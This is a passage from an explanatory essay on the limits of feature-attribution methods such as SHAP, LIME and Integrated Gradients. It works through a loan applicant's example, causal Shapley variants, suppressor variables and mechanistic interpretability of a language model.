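The four members of the group hold two, three, three and four accounts. Their points for accounts are 20, 30, 30 and 20 under the lender's rule and 20, 40, 40 and 0 under the rival, so the average is 25 under both. Both rules therefore give Ana 40 points, a reference average of 65 and scores of −10 and −15. But if she closes one account, she gains 10 points under the lender's rule and loses 10 under the rival.

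To cover every way of reading the scores, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's inference as a hypothesis test. Let the null hypothesis be that Ana's points fall as her accounts increase, for changes of up to one account, and let the alternative be that they rise. A test takes the scores and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability. That probability is 0 or 1 if the reader follows a fixed rule, and something in between if the reader leaves part of the decision to chance. The specificity of the test is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when it is true. The sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. Both refer to the models on which the test does worst. The theorem states that, for any complete and linear method and any test,

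specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A perfect test would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the null hypothesis at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which already reaches the limit. So the scores don't guarantee that a reader will do better than random guessing.

The two rules in the table are enough to prove this for Ana's list. Her scores are the same under both rules, so any test must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability, r, under both. Under the lender's rule the null hypothesis is true and the test keeps it with probability 1 − r, so the specificity can't be higher than 1 − r. Under the rival rule the null hypothesis is false and the test rejects it with probability r, so the sensitivity can't be higher than r. The sensitivity and specificity therefore add up to at most 1.

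The general proof uses the same trick for any scores. One chooses how the model should behave near the applicant, then alters its behavior farther away until the group's average produces the required score. This works only if some of the reference group lies outside the range of changes in question and the class of possible models is flexible enough to include the altered model. Functions made of straight segments, like lines joining the points in the table, are flexible enough, and neural networks with ReLU units, a very common type, can represent them. The same trick can also produce two models that behave identically near the applicant but give her very different scores.

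The same bound applies to the question of whether the model responds to a feature at all near a given case, which a developer might ask about a watermark in an image. A score near zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect near that case, as Eva's income score of 0 illustrated.

### Does it happen with real models?

The theorem shows that the method fails in some cases, but not how often those cases come up. A lender is unlikely to award 40 points for three accounts and none for four, and a method that fails on such a rule might still be reliable for the models that people use.

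Even a simple curve can often mislead. If a model's curve is symmetric around the middle of the data, as x² is around 0, then people at x and −x get the same score but have opposite slopes. A small increase in the feature would raise the model's output for one and lower it for the other, so any fixed rule for reading the direction of the effect from the score's sign is right for only one of them.

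Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks. They repeatedly trained a network on real data and compared its SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores with how its output responded when a feature changed. One task was to predict whether the output rose or fell, and the other was to predict whether it changed at all. On a wine-quality dataset, for example, tests that used either method to predict the direction did about as well as random guessing (specificity was close to 1 − sensitivity). The same was true of tests for whether the output changed at all on a well-known collection of small images.

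Accuracy alone can be misleading. If the output rises in 80% of cases, someone who always answers "it rises" will be right 80% of the time without looking at a single score. With this taken into account, the tests did no better than guessing.

These were ordinary networks, trained to high accuracy and not designed to fool a test, so it is hard to dismiss the theorem as relevant only to contrived rules. The results don't show, however, that SHAP must fail on every trained model.

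### Models simple enough to escape

The theorem does not apply to a model that only adds up weighted features, because no distant part of such a model can be changed without changing the rest. Each of its interventional SHAP scores is a feature's weight times its distance from the average, so anyone who knows the distance can divide the score by it to get the weight. Ana earns €1,000 less than the average in her group and scores −10 for income, so each additional €1,000 adds 10 points.

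An Integrated Gradients score can mislead someone who doesn't know how far each feature is from its reference value. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) uses the model f = x₁ − x₂ as an example. At the input (1, −1), with a reference of zero for both features, each feature gets a score of +1. Someone who took this as advice to raise both features equally would leave the output unchanged, because it rises when the first feature goes up but falls when the second does. The paper considers scientists who want to influence an outcome, and it cites the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a broader form of the same limitation.

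*$\phi$-Table* (2025) used invented data with two features that had straight-line effects, one with a symmetric curve, a pair that mattered only in combination, and some that were redundant or useless. The study ranked the features by the size of their SHAP scores, then fitted a weighted sum to the model's output to look for the direction of each feature's effect. In all 100 repetitions, the weighted sum gave the two straight-line features the right sign. Many of the other features that SHAP ranked as important had no clear direction, so no method can give a general answer to whether they should be raised or lowered.

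In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine how simple a model must be for an explanation of it to be informative. Suppose we know only that the lender's model belongs to some class, such as all decision trees. Ana's result rules out the trees that would have given her a different result, and an explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining trees form a less complex class than before. Their measure is Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a class can match random labels.

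By this measure, SHAP scores are informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. The slope at a single point is not informative about differentiable functions in general, because a function can have tiny, steep wiggles that set the slope at that point and affect almost nothing else. It is informative if the function's slopes and curvature are limited. Developers could therefore make an explanation more useful by guaranteeing that the model is simple in a similar way. They could also guarantee that the explanation holds for all inputs close to the applicant's.

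This standard is demanding because it concerns what one can learn about the model as a whole. An explanation can fail it and still answer one question correctly. For example, "The lender would approve you with three accounts" also counts as uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but Ana could act on it.

### Slopes and small changes

Ana's and Ben's LIME weights, −10 and +10 per account, correctly point in opposite directions. The slope of a smooth model at an applicant's position shows whether the output rises or falls for a small enough change, but it can be wrong about larger changes. Bilodeau and colleagues note that it gives only very local information. Ana's weight implies that closing three accounts, which would leave her with two, would gain her 30 points, but she would gain only 10.

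In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested Kumar and colleagues' point on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants saw a case and a model's output and had to say whether the output would increase if a particular feature increased. Some also saw SHAP scores and others LIME weights, with 20 people in each group. They practised on 15 examples, with feedback after every five, and then answered 15 more without feedback. The dataset and the model could differ from one example to the next, so memorising how one model behaved was little help.

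The researchers also trained computer programs to answer the same question from the same information. If a program does badly even after training on many examples, that suggests the explanation doesn't contain the answer, or that the answer is hard to find there.

| Explanation | People's accuracy | Program's accuracy after 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 60.3% |
| SHAP | 41.4% | 64.9% |
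| LIME | 69.4% | 99.7% |

People with SHAP scores did no better than guessing. They averaged below 50%, but the difference from people who had no explanation was not significant. The program gained less than five percentage points from SHAP, so better instructions would probably not have helped people much. LIME weights gave the program nearly everything it needed. People varied widely in how well they used the weights, and the researchers think many, but not all, learned how. With 20 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for LIME users runs from about 57% to 82%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

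*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves a separate impossibility theorem that covers every method that gives each feature a number, including slopes and LIME. The theorem treats the numbers as a direction in which a person could change their features. It shows that for some models, no method can meet two requirements at once. The numbers must point to a feasible change that would improve a person's result enough, whenever such a change exists, and people with nearly the same features must get nearly the same numbers.

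Their example is a website that rejects profile photos with too little contrast. It squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and accepts the photo if the result is high enough. Suppose a user can change only the brightness of the person. The advice should be to brighten the person if they are slightly brighter than the background, and to darken them if they are slightly darker. Advice that changes gradually from one to the other must pass through zero when the two are equally bright. At that point it recommends no change, although either change would work. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people several options instead of one. This theorem does not apply to linear models either.

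### Asking the model instead

Anyone with access to the lender's program can enter a three to see how having three accounts would affect Ana's result. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this kind of direct querying can succeed where SHAP and Integrated Gradients fail. To test whether a model responds to a feature near a given case, a user can try random values of the feature within the chosen range and compare the outputs. If the model is constant there, the test will never find a difference, so its specificity is 1. If the output varies by a noticeable amount and can't change arbitrarily fast, each query has some minimum chance of revealing the variation. With a 1% chance per query, for example, 500 queries would miss it less than 1% of the time.

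Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, used queries to check how well importance scores would serve refused borrowers. In one test, they trained a logistic regression model on data from the credit-scoring company FICO covering 5,842 people. This kind of model adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. For each person the model refused, they listed the four features with the highest SHAP scores, much as lenders do in refusal letters. They then tried every feasible change to each feature.

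Of the people refused, 41.0% could have been approved by changing a single feature, 36.8% would have had to change two or more at once, and 22.2% had no feasible way to be approved. Only 22.7% of the SHAP lists and 7.3% of the LIME lists included a feature that would have been enough by itself.

These figures qualify two of the replies to the theorem. A logistic regression is about as close to a linear model as lenders are likely to use, yet most people's lists still contained no useful feature. LIME, which did well on Mechanical Turk, did worse than SHAP here, apparently because the questions were different. The Mechanical Turk participants had to say which way the output would move, whereas a borrower needs a change she can make that is big enough to reverse the decision. Part of the problem was that the lists included features nobody can change, such as age, but leaving those out raised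 the share of SHAP lists with a useful feature only to 29.7%.

Cheon and colleagues propose replacing importance scores with responsiveness scores. A feature's responsiveness score is the proportion of feasible changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval. If Ana could hold any number of accounts from zero to six, she would have six alternatives to her present five. Only one of them, three accounts, would get her approved, so her responsiveness score for accounts would be 1/6. Ben's would also be 1/6, because only one of his six alternatives would get him approved. The score therefore identifies a feature worth changing, but like SHAP, it doesn't distinguish between Ana and Ben.

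Cheon and colleagues recognise this problem and found real examples of it. They trained a model made of many decision trees on another lending dataset and examined more than 23,000 refusals. One applicant had a monthly income of 4,100, and the only change to it that would have led to approval was earning at least 581 less. Another was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her only if she had reduced this to between 65.1% and 67.7% or to below about 50%, so reducing it to 66% would have worked but reducing it to 55% would not. These cases make the rival rule, which gives 40 points for three accounts and none for four, more plausible.

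The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* objects to what it calls "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method until researchers have defined perfectly what it measures. The author accepts many criticisms of SHAP and similar methods, but mostly as guidance for research. This defence is reasonable when someone wants a rough idea of which features a model uses and has nothing better. It is weaker when someone wants to know what a particular change would do, because the lender can find out by rerunning its program with that change.

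Querying gets harder when several features have to change together. Ana's options include having four accounts and an income of €3,500, which a search that changes one feature at a time would miss. Two features are still easy to search, but five features with ten possible values each have 100,000 combinations. Ana also can't run these queries unless the lender gives her access. Otherwise, the lender has to choose which changes to try and which results to put in its letter.

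## Causes of the prediction and causes in the world

Suppose the lender runs its program for Ana and correctly tells her that she would be approved if she had three accounts. She closes two and gets the loan. But the lender uses its rule to find people who will repay, and closing the accounts may not have made Ana more likely to repay.

### Three claims behind one bar

Software often draws importance scores as a bar chart. A long bar for accounts invites three claims:

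- The number of accounts moved the model's output.
- The number of accounts is associated with repayment, meaning that people with different numbers of accounts repay at different rates.
- The number of accounts affects repayment, so changing it would make a borrower more or less likely to repay.

A model cause is an input whose change alters the model's output, while a world cause is a factor whose change alters the real outcome. Accounts are a model cause under the lender's rule because changing them changes its output. They are also a world cause only if changing them alters borrowers' real outcomes.

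Suppose the lender wrote its rule after looking at 200 earlier loans, and some of the borrowers were short of money when they applied.

| | Short of money | Not short of money | All borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accounts | 12 of 20 repaid | 76 of 80 repaid | 88 of 100 repaid |
| Five accounts | 48 of 80 repaid | 19 of 20 repaid | 67 of 100 repaid |

Borrowers with three accounts repaid more often than those with five, so the number of accounts helps to predict repayment. But 60% of borrowers who were short of money repaid, and 95% of the others, whether they had three accounts or five. Being short of money made people more likely to open more accounts and to default. A common cause like this is called a confounder. If Ana is short of money, closing two of her five accounts moves her from a group where 67% repaid to one where 88% did, but her own chance of repaying is still 60%. The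 lender never recorded who was short of money, so the feature-importance chart doesn't show this cause of default.

A proxy is a feature that helps a prediction because it stands in for something else. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) deliberately created one in *FADO*. They used data from a marketing experiment in which a retailer sent an e-mail to randomly chosen customers and recorded who then visited its website. They added a column of made-up values that were correlated with who had received the e-mail. This column can help predict visits, but changing its values doesn't change who receives the e-mail.

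A feature may also be an effect of the outcome. For example, a symptom helps a model detect a disease, but treating the symptom may not cure the disease.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that "explanation" in this field generally means an account of how a model works, not of how the world works. Readers can't tell this from the word alone. Sarpong and Commey say that mistaking importance scores for causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

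### A large score for an irrelevant input

Confounded features and proxies are at least associated with the outcome. Some features get large scores without even that. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a model with two inputs that has to recover a signal, which is either 1 or −1. Noise distorts the first input, and the second input is the noise alone:

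input 1 = signal + noise

input 2 = noise

The best model subtracts one from the other:

output = input 1 − input 2 = signal

Input 2 alone can't predict the signal, because the noise it contains is unrelated to the signal. But the model needs input 2 to remove that noise from input 1. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and the output is 1. If both inputs average 0 in the reference group, their SHAP scores are +4 and −3. Someone who saw only the scores would probably take input 2 as strong evidence against a signal of 1. If the noise is −3 instead, the inputs are −2 and −3 and the output is still 1, but the scores are −2 and +3. Input 1, the only informative input, now has a negative score, and the irrelevant input 2 has the larger score, so someone who kept only the top feature would keep the wrong one.

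Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for many methods in a more general version of this problem. For the inputs 4 and 3, the main methods give the following results.

| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, interventional | +4 | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients, from a reference of 0 | +4 | −3 |
| LIME, up to a common scale | +1 | −1 |
| Nearest counterfactual | lower it from 4 to 3.5 | raise it from 3 to 3.5 |
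| Covariance of the input with the output | 1 | 0 |

A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have to change for the model to give a different result. In this example, the nearest such change reaches the border between the two answers, where the output is 0, and it involves both inputs. The covariance method gives the correct result for input 2 because it uses the data as well as the model, and across many cases input 2 doesn't rise or fall with the output.

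However, looking at one input at a time can miss information that comes only from combining inputs. Suppose two inputs are each 1 or −1 at random and the target is their product. Knowing one input doesn't help predict the target, but knowing both is enough to calculate it. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) use a similar example to argue that a method has to consider features in combination.

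Their main example of a suppressor is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified formula, the glucose reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate eaten + 40 (if the patient has diabetes) + noise

Without noise, a patient who has diabetes and has eaten nothing gets a reading of 125, and so does a patient without diabetes who has eaten 100 units of carbohydrate. A good model lowers its estimate of diabetes when the patient has had a large breakfast, because the breakfast explains the high reading. Carbohydrate therefore gets a negative score, and a reader might wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

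### Is the score wrong?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that importance scores and counterfactuals both fail here. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which any feature a method marks as important must be statistically associated with the target. SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all lack this property. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) supports this argument with data, reporting that many popular methods did poorly on a benchmark where the right answers were known.

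Haufe and colleagues are mainly concerned with how people use the results. A doctor who knows that a disease is unrelated to age may reject a good model because age has a high score. But blood pressure rises with age, so the model may need age to identify unusual blood pressure. Similarly, a hiring program that gives weight to sex may be favouring men, or it may be correcting a test result that differs between the sexes for reasons unrelated to the job. The score doesn't distinguish the two. Haufe and colleagues also say it would be irresponsible to use counterfactuals to try to change the real outcome, since the suggested change may be to a suppressor or a symptom.

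The reply is that the scores are right about the model. If we change input 2 from 3 to 0 and leave input 1 at 4, the output goes from 1 to 4. Input 2 is a model cause, and a method that gave it a score of 0 would hide this. Chen and colleagues call interventional scores "true to the model" in this sense, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses the phrase. Haufe and colleagues accept that most methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they answer that this isn't enough for the purposes people have in mind, such as checking a model against medical knowledge or choosing a treatment.

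The word "uses" also poses a difficulty. In the real world, more noise would raise both inputs by the same amount, so the output would stay at 1. The output changes only if someone edits one input and leaves the other alone. That edit is a fair test of the program, but it describes a change that may never happen to a patient.

The reply seems right for Ana, who can ask what moved the program's output whether or not accounts have anything to do with repayment. A doctor choosing a treatment, however, needs to know what affects the patient. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) makes a similar distinction, favoring interventional scores in court and conditional scores in a hospital. But conditional scores only reflect associations, and in Wilming and colleagues' problem they also give the suppressor a nonzero score. A hospital therefore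 needs another source of causal knowledge to learn what would help a patient.

### Telling the method what causes what

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) average only over the orders of adding features in which known causes come before their effects, rather than over every possible order. Someone must supply the causal knowledge, but it can be partial, such as that age comes before education.

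Fay's conditional scores depend on what the lender assumes about cause, even though her file and the rule stay the same. The scores were −7.5 each, because whichever feature came first got the full −15. If the lender assumes that income affects how many accounts people open, income always comes first, so Fay gets −15 for income and 0 for accounts. If the lender assumes the opposite, the scores swap.

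Frye and colleagues tested the method on census data, with a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They assumed only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight features, which include marital status and occupation. Sex had a relatively small ordinary score but the largest asymmetric score, accounting for about 3% of the model's accuracy. Its asymmetric score was larger because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. This score is useful for someone looking for hidden discrimination, but it doesn't measure how much sex affects income, because the method still relies on associations in the data and the experiment had no known effect to compare with.

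*Causal Shapley Values* replaces those associations with interventions. To calculate v for a set of features, one imagines setting them to the person's values and letting the other features change according to their causes. The paper's example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. The season affects the temperature, but not the other way round. Suppose the temperature averages 10°C over the year, 5°C in winter and 15°C in autumn, and the model predicts 10 more rentals for each extra degree. On a 13°C day, it predicts 30 more rentals than average.

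| Scores | Winter: season | Winter: temperature | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | +30 | 0 | +30 |
| Causal | −25 | +55 | +25 | +5 |
| Causal, with season always first | −50 | +80 | +50 | −20 |

The interventional scores are the same on both days, although 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. The causal scores take this difference into account. Making it winter lowers the expected temperature by 5 degrees, which lowers the prediction by 50 if the season comes first but doesn't change it if the temperature is already fixed. The season's causal score is the average of these two effects, −25.

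A model might predict hotel bookings from the season and ignore the temperature. Conditional scores still give the temperature some credit, because it varies with the season. Its causal score is 0, because making a day warmer doesn't change the season. To calculate causal scores correctly, the user has to specify which features affect which. The paper works through four causal structures that all produce the same distribution of features, so data of this kind can't show which structure is correct. In the *shapr* package, the user gives a full or partial causal order and also has to state which groups of features share a hidden common cause.

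*Causal Shapley Values* also criticises the asymmetric method for being sensitive to causal links of zero strength. For example, a model might output 1 when two random binary inputs differ and 0 when they are equal. When the output is 1, each input scores ¼. If the user adds a causal link of zero strength from the first input to the second, the asymmetric scores change to 0 and ½, while the symmetric causal scores stay at ¼.

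Both methods explain the model's prediction, so they can still mislead someone who wants to know about the outcome. Martin and Haufe calculated causal Shapley values for their breakfast example, and carbohydrate again got negative scores for diabetes. Their own method, cc-Shapley, observes the feature of interest but sets the others by intervention. Once the glucose reading is set, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so a large breakfast is no longer an alternative explanation for a high reading and scores 0. In a second invented dataset, ordinary Shapley values suggested that a high body mass index went with a lower risk of diabetes, and cc-Shapley suggested the opposite.

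The method assumes a known causal graph, which according to the paper usually requires expert knowledge, and its scores no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. The scores also don't identify causes in the world. The glucose reading still gets a high score, even though it is a result of diabetes and lowering it wouldn't cure the disease.

### Predicting the effects of interventions

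FADO tries to do without a causal graph from the user. Flaxman and colleagues generated artificial tables of data from random causal models, so they knew what intervening on each feature would do. They then trained a neural network to predict these effects from the table alone. Given a new table, it estimates the following for each feature i:

τᵢ = ( E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)] ) / σ

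Y is the outcome, E is its average, and σ is its standard deviation. The features are rescaled so that −1 and +1 mean one standard deviation below and above average. An effect of 0.5 means that moving the feature from −1 to +1 raises the outcome by half a standard deviation.

FADO still relies on causal assumptions, because the real data have to resemble its artificial data, which came from 11 families of causal models. When several causal models fit a table equally well but imply different effects, FADO gives a weighted average of those effects, which may not be correct under any of the models.

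On new artificial data, FADO's estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.79 to 0.98, depending on the type of data. SHAP scores correlated with them at 0.34 to 0.64, although SHAP was not meant to estimate these effects. FADO did worst on data from linear models with normally distributed noise and from models with hidden confounders, where the effects are hard or impossible to identify.

Flaxman and colleagues also took real features, simulated an outcome and added decoy columns whose true effect was zero. FADO estimated average effects below 0.01 in size for columns of pure noise. For proxies, its estimates were between 0.18 and 0.53, whereas an ordinary regression on all the features gave less than 0.02. For leaks, which are columns calculated from the outcome itself, FADO's estimates were between 0.35 and 1.12, better than the regression's but still far from zero. The paper's conclusion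 that FADO reliably zeroes out proxies seems too generous.

FADO did worse in the e-mail experiment. It gave a leaked copy of the outcome an effect of 1.03 and the e-mail itself −0.01, missing the one real treatment in the table. SHAP also ranked the leak first. Across 124 randomised trials without decoys, FADO's estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, compared with 0.96 for CausalPFN, a method designed to estimate the effect of a chosen treatment. These trials are an easier test than a lender's records of people who chose for themselves, because random assignment removes confounding from the treatment column and comparing the two groups already gives the effect.

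Even a perfect version of FADO wouldn't explain why the lender refused Ana, because it analyses the data, not the lender's program. It might show that closing accounts has no effect on repayment, which would be a reason to criticise the rule.

### How researchers read the scores

Trained researchers often treat explanations of a model as facts about the world without noticing. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business research papers that had used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. They found that 42% clearly presented the scores as facts about the data, and another 15% were ambiguous. Top journals published 76% of the papers in the first group and 73% of the whole sample, so the error was apparently no less common in those journals.

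Some papers took a positive score to mean that a feature had a "facilitative effect" on the outcome. Others advised policy makers to raise the highest-scoring features, or hotel managers to plan services around them. One recommended a machine-learning model with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression. The 42% covers claims about associations as well as causes, so it is not an estimate of how many papers made causal claims.

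Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications using a known approval rule and trained a neural network that was right 86% of the time. For one married applicant, the SHAP score for being married was negative, even though being married slightly raised the chance of approval under the true rule. SHAP also ranked late payments first, but credit score had the largest true effect.

The two errors probably have different sources. The applicant had no late payments and the average was about 12, so SHAP should give that feature a large score. The mistake is reading that score as the size of an effect. The wrong sign for marriage may come from the network, which could easily have failed to learn such a small effect. A score can describe the model correctly and still be wrong about the world because the model is wrong.

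Dividing each SHAP score by the feature's distance from its average brought the results closer to the true effects, but didn't remove the problem. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using the scores only to suggest hypotheses, and testing these by other means. The lender could, for example, check whether borrowers who were equally short of money repaid at different rates depending on how many accounts they held.

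## What a list of important features leaves out about how a model works

Ana may also want to know what the lender's program did with her file. A full answer describes the parts of the process, what each part does and how they combine to produce the result. Philosophers of science call such a process a mechanism. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to a final one. In one of its examples, a nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules, which drift across the gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The order matters, because the molecules can't bind before they cross. If we write a mechanism as A → B → C but can't say what activity an arrow stands for, our explanation has a gap.

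Machamer and colleagues accept that statements about inputs and outputs are useful, but call it "artificial and impoverished" to describe a mechanism in those terms alone. They wrote about biology and left open whether their account fits other fields, but it seems to fit the lender's program easily. One step scores income, another scores accounts, a third adds the two scores, and a fourth compares the total with 55. None of these steps appears in Ana's list of −10 for income and −15 for accounts.

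Ana could also ask "How did this happen?" about the choices people made. She might want to know how the lender built its model, including which past loans it looked at and why it settled on 10 points per €1,000. Or she might want to know how the lender turns points into decisions. Somebody chose the cutoff of 55, and the lender could have asked its staff to review everyone between 40 and 55 by hand. Ana's points would have been the same, but she might have got the loan. A legal duty to explain the procedure, discussed in a later section, may cover how the lender uses the points as well as how the program calculates them.

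### Thresholds, combinations and order

Ana's scores account for her 40 points, and they would be the same if the threshold were 40 and the lender had approved her. We could instead explain the decision by counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The lender approved three of the four people in her reference group, so the average is 0.75. If all four had Ana's income, the lender would approve two of them, and if all four had her accounts, it would approve one. Her SHAP scores are then −0.25 for income and −0.5 for accounts. These scores depend on the threshold, but nobody could work out the exact threshold from them, because any threshold above 50 and up to 60 gives the same two scores.

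Combinations disappear too. We saw earlier that features get equal scores when a model multiplies them, provided they are independent and average 0. The working shows why. Take the model f = x₁ × x₂, which Kumar and colleagues use in a more general form, and a case where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10. The average output is

- 0 if we know neither input
- 1 × 0 = 0 if we know only x₁
- 0 × 10 = 0 if we know only x₂
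- 1 × 10 = 10 if we know both.

The input we add second gets credit for the whole 10. Each input comes second in half the orders, so each scores 5, even though one input's value is ten times the other's.

A model that adds its inputs can produce the same list. For g = 5x₁ + 0.5x₂, the output is again 10, the average is again 0, and each input again scores 5. But if x₁ falls to 0, f drops to 0 and g drops only to 5. The effect of each input depends on the other in f but not in g, and someone who had only the scores could not detect this large difference.

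The order of the steps is even harder to recover. Suppose two other lenders both approve people who hold at most four accounts and earn at least €3,000. One checks the accounts first and stops if there are too many, and the other starts with income. They make the same decision about everybody, so any method that uses only inputs and outputs gives the same scores for both. Ana, with her five accounts, fails either way, but only the second lender's program ever reads her income. (The orders in the Shapley formula are steps in calculating a score and have nothing to do with the order in which a program works.)

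What a feature list leaves out matters more for large models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that two models that behave identically may work in radically different ways. One may rely on a pattern that holds generally, and the other on a shortcut that fails when the inputs change.

### Do explanation algorithms answer only one question?

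In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) argue that current explanation algorithms can answer only one type of question. They list seven questions that Alice, an imagined user, might ask after her spam filter catches a message.

| Alice's question | Can an explanation algorithm answer it? |
|---|---|
| Why did the filter classify this message as spam? | No. The answer lies in how people built the filter. |
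| How does the filter distinguish spam from other messages? | Yes. |
| What distinguishes the two in the training data? | Only as a by-product of explaining the filter. |
| How does the filter work? | No. The answer includes how people built it. |
| Does it work like my old filter? | There is no need. Complex models hardly ever work alike. |
| Why does it disagree with me? | There is no need. A complex model is bound to differ from a person. |
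| What makes a message spam? | No. That is a question about the world. |

They rephrase the remaining question as how a simple function of "interpreted attributes" can stand in for the model. An interpreted attribute is one that people can understand and discuss, such as the sender's domain. Many models instead use long rows of numbers with no everyday meaning, so an explanation algorithm has to approximate the model with something simpler, translate its attributes into familiar ones, or both. Translation is trivial for the lender's model, since everybody knows what an account is, but it may be difficult or even impossible for a model whose inputs are the colour values of pixels.

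The argument describes LIME well, because a LIME explanation is a simple function of this kind. It also rightly separates questions about the model from questions about spam. But some of the eliminations are doubtful. Alice's first question may be about which words made the difference, rather than how people built the filter. Renftle and colleagues describe a way to answer that, which is to alter a few words until the filter lets the message through. They count such counterfactuals, like importance scores, as local approximations of the model. But "the lender would approve you with three accounts" is an exact report of the model's output for one other input.

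The claim that explanation algorithms leave out how a model came about is also too broad for the whole field, though it seems right about methods that replace a complex model with a simple one. Barez and colleagues cover a family of methods, including one from 2017, that trace a model's behaviour back to the training examples that influenced it. Even a perfect representation of the function a model computes can leave open how the model computes it. The two lenders who check accounts and income in different orders have the same function, so a representation of that function can't distinguish them.

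### Models that people can read

A lender can avoid much of this trouble by using a model that people can read. A scorecard gives points for each answer on a form, and the applicant adds them up. A short decision tree asks a few yes-or-no questions in order. An additive model has a separate curve for each feature and adds their heights, so the curve for accounts could show at a glance that three is best. For applicants with up to six accounts, the lender's whole rule also fits in a table:

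| Accounts | Lowest income for approval |
|---|---|
| 3 | €2,500 |
| 2 or 4 | €3,500 |
| 1 or 5 | €4,500 |
| 0 or 6 | €5,500 |

The table contains the thresholds and combinations that Ana's scores leave out, and she could use it without any training. It doesn't show the order in which the program does its arithmetic, but that order doesn't matter here.

People who can follow a model may still miss its mistakes. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a sizable mistake, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. A model may also be readable for one person and not for another. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish between models whose computations are opaque even to their developers, models whose scientific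 basis is unknown to specialists in the subject, and models that make no intuitive sense to a layperson. An additive model with 200 curves might satisfy a developer but be useless to Ana.

If the lender already has a model that nobody can interpret, it can try rule extraction, which means training a tree or a list of rules to imitate the model. The training uses the original model's outputs, not the true outcomes. The imitation's fidelity is the share of cases in which it agrees with the original, and simpler imitations generally have lower fidelity.

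Suppose someone extracts a rule from the lender's model that approves anyone who earns at least €3,500 and holds two to four accounts. The rule matches the model's decisions for all four members of Ana's reference group, so its fidelity there is 100%. It also matches the decisions for Ana, Ben and Eva. But it would refuse Carla, who earns €3,000 and holds three accounts, and Dan, who earns €5,000 and holds five, both of whom the lender approved. Anyone who reports a fidelity figure should therefore say which cases it covers.

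Afroogh and colleagues think this kind of explanation defeats itself. If the second model were completely faithful, the first would no longer be a black box or need explaining, so the second must be unfaithful or its faithfulness unknown. This seems too quick, because the lender can measure fidelity on as many applicants as it likes and can run both models on Ana's file before writing to her. An imitation that matches the lender's model 98% of the time, including for Ana and people like her, could still be useful. The objection has more force when the lender presents the extracted rule as how its model works, since a close match in outputs is no evidence that the two models follow the same steps.

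### Tracing a computation inside a neural network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the computations inside a neural network that link its inputs to its output. Barez and colleagues contrast this with SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, which identify the inputs that matter but not those computations.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin. To check, the researchers trained a more readable replacement for part of the network, with 30 million components, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. Researchers also call these components features, although they are not inputs. A graph of how the components influenced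 one another showed a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas together with "capital" to Austin.

Since the graph describes the replacement, the researchers tested it on the original network. When they suppressed the components for Dallas, those for Texas weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the components for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model goes through an intermediate step, although it also used a more direct shortcut. No list of important inputs could have included that step, because the word "Texas" isn't in the sentence.

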